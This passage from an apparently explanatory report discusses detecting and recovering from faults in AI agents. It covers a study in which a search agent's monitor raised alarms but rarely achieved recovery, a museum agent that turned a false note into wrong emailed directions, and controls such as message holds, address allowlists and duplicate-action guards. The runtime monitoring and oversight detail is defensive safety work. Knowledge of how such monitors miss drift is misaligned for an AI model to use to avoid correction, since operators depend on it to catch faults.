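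The documentation also described four modules for successive phases of a task, but each was a policy for the whole task, and a timer switched between them. With the same total training, a single policy still held the target arrangement at the end of 73.4 per cent of the episodes that reached it, compared with 2.3 per cent for the four modules. When the researchers let a module finish its work before the switch, the result improved on every seed. A gate that tested each module separately could miss this kind of fault, because the problem lay in the switching.

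An old module, like any restored version, may no longer suit its environment, but it has a clear boundary. The museum agent's false sentence could pass from a note to a summary to a skill because the agent wrote each new item using earlier ones.

### Why detection may not lead to recovery

The robot could return to an earlier module once a dip was detected. In other systems, a monitor may detect a fault that no response can fix. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) measured detection and recovery separately in an agent that searches for evidence to answer a question.

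The agent represents its current understanding as a list of numbers and compares it with each passage its search tool retrieves. The mismatch is

ν = 1 − cos(expected evidence, retrieved evidence),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Or squares the mismatch, divides it by its normal size and averages the result over three steps. The monitor raises an alarm when this average exceeds a threshold that normal runs rarely cross. The agent counts as recovered when the average falls back to 85 per cent of the threshold or less.

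In Or's experiment, the agent took 30 steps in each of 120 episodes. From step 5 onwards, Or made the search tool answer a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages. The full recovery system had three responses: tool fallback changes how the agent gets its evidence, gain modulation limits how strongly new evidence changes its understanding, and rollback moves its understanding back towards an earlier state.

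| Version of the agent | Episodes with an alarm | Recovery after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery system | 7% | 0% |
| Full recovery system | 79% | 3% |
| Without tool fallback | 78% | 0% |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% |
| Without gain modulation | 100% | 19% |

Removing the tool fallback left detection almost unchanged but reduced recovery to zero. The paper concludes that recovery is impossible without changing how the agent gets its evidence. This is plausible, because an agent that returns to an earlier state but keeps using the same broken tool will soon go wrong again. But the numbers are weak support for it, because the full system recovered in only about three of its 95 detected episodes. Even if the fallback made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three recoveries fell among the runs that had it.

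The results for rollback are harder to explain. According to Or, rollback makes recovery more frequent, but in the table recovery rose from 3 to 11 per cent when Or removed rollback.

Another problem is that recovery is defined as requiring the mismatch to shrink, which can happen because the evidence improves or because the agent adapts to the wrong evidence. The agent with no recovery system adapted to the wrong evidence, and its mismatch fell as it drifted towards the wrong question. This probably explains why it set off so few alarms. Adapting to the wrong evidence may also explain the higher recovery rate without gain modulation, since that agent could adapt more quickly. The image classifiers that became confidently wrong also made their own errors harder to detect.

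The percentages are unlikely to apply to other agents, because Or used one set of questions and an agent not designed to answer them well, and the main fault never went away during an episode. The agent also didn't carry what it learned from one episode to the next. When Or delayed the evidence instead of replacing it, detection stayed at 79 per cent but recovery rose to 12 per cent.

Detection differs from recovery in a much wider range of cases, because timely detection is only the first of the four recovery conditions. At the museum, a perfect monitor might raise an alarm the moment the false email went out, but the school would still have the wrong directions.

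### Actions outside the agent

Chen and colleagues recommend sorting an agent's external effects by whether operators can correct them, revoke them or only report them. A similar scheme sorts actions by whether operators can reverse them, compensate for them or do neither.

The museum's email could belong in any of these categories, depending on when someone finds the mistake. Before the email leaves the outbox, staff can delete it, which reverses the action completely. After the school has read it, staff can compensate by sending the right directions. If a pupil in a wheelchair has already arrived at a flight of steps and missed the visit, an apology or a second invitation may help, but neither can undo what happened.

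Holding messages before sending them gives staff longer to cancel them. The agent wrote the email on Thursday and staff found the false note on Friday, so a two-day hold would have let them stop the email. Holding every message that long would make the agent much less useful, but the museum could hold only those written with a new skill. A record of which skill produced each message would also let staff find every school that needed a correction.

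Limiting what an agent may do helps when a mistake goes undetected. Springdrift can send email only to addresses on a fixed list, and its other safety checks cannot override that list. A school on the list could still receive false directions, but the restriction would limit how far they could spread.

Rollback can cause new external effects. If the museum restores Wednesday's memory, the agent has no record of Thursday's email and may send it again. Repeating a payment could charge someone twice. AID-Guard, a system described in the survey, keeps a lasting record of each authorised action. If a crash leaves an action's outcome uncertain, AID-Guard blocks a second attempt until it confirms that the first had no effect. Researchers observed no duplicate actions in 80 test sequences involving a payment service and an email service. In a separate test, however, the strictest version lowered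 the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

An agent can also relearn a false claim from the external effects of its earlier actions. Suppose the museum removes the note, summary and skill, and the school then replies, "Thank you, we'll use the step-free side entrance." The agent could save this as a new note and start the process again. Staff would therefore do better to replace the false note than to delete it. If the new note reads "The side entrance has three steps, checked by staff on Friday", the agent has a reason to reject the claim when it next receives it.
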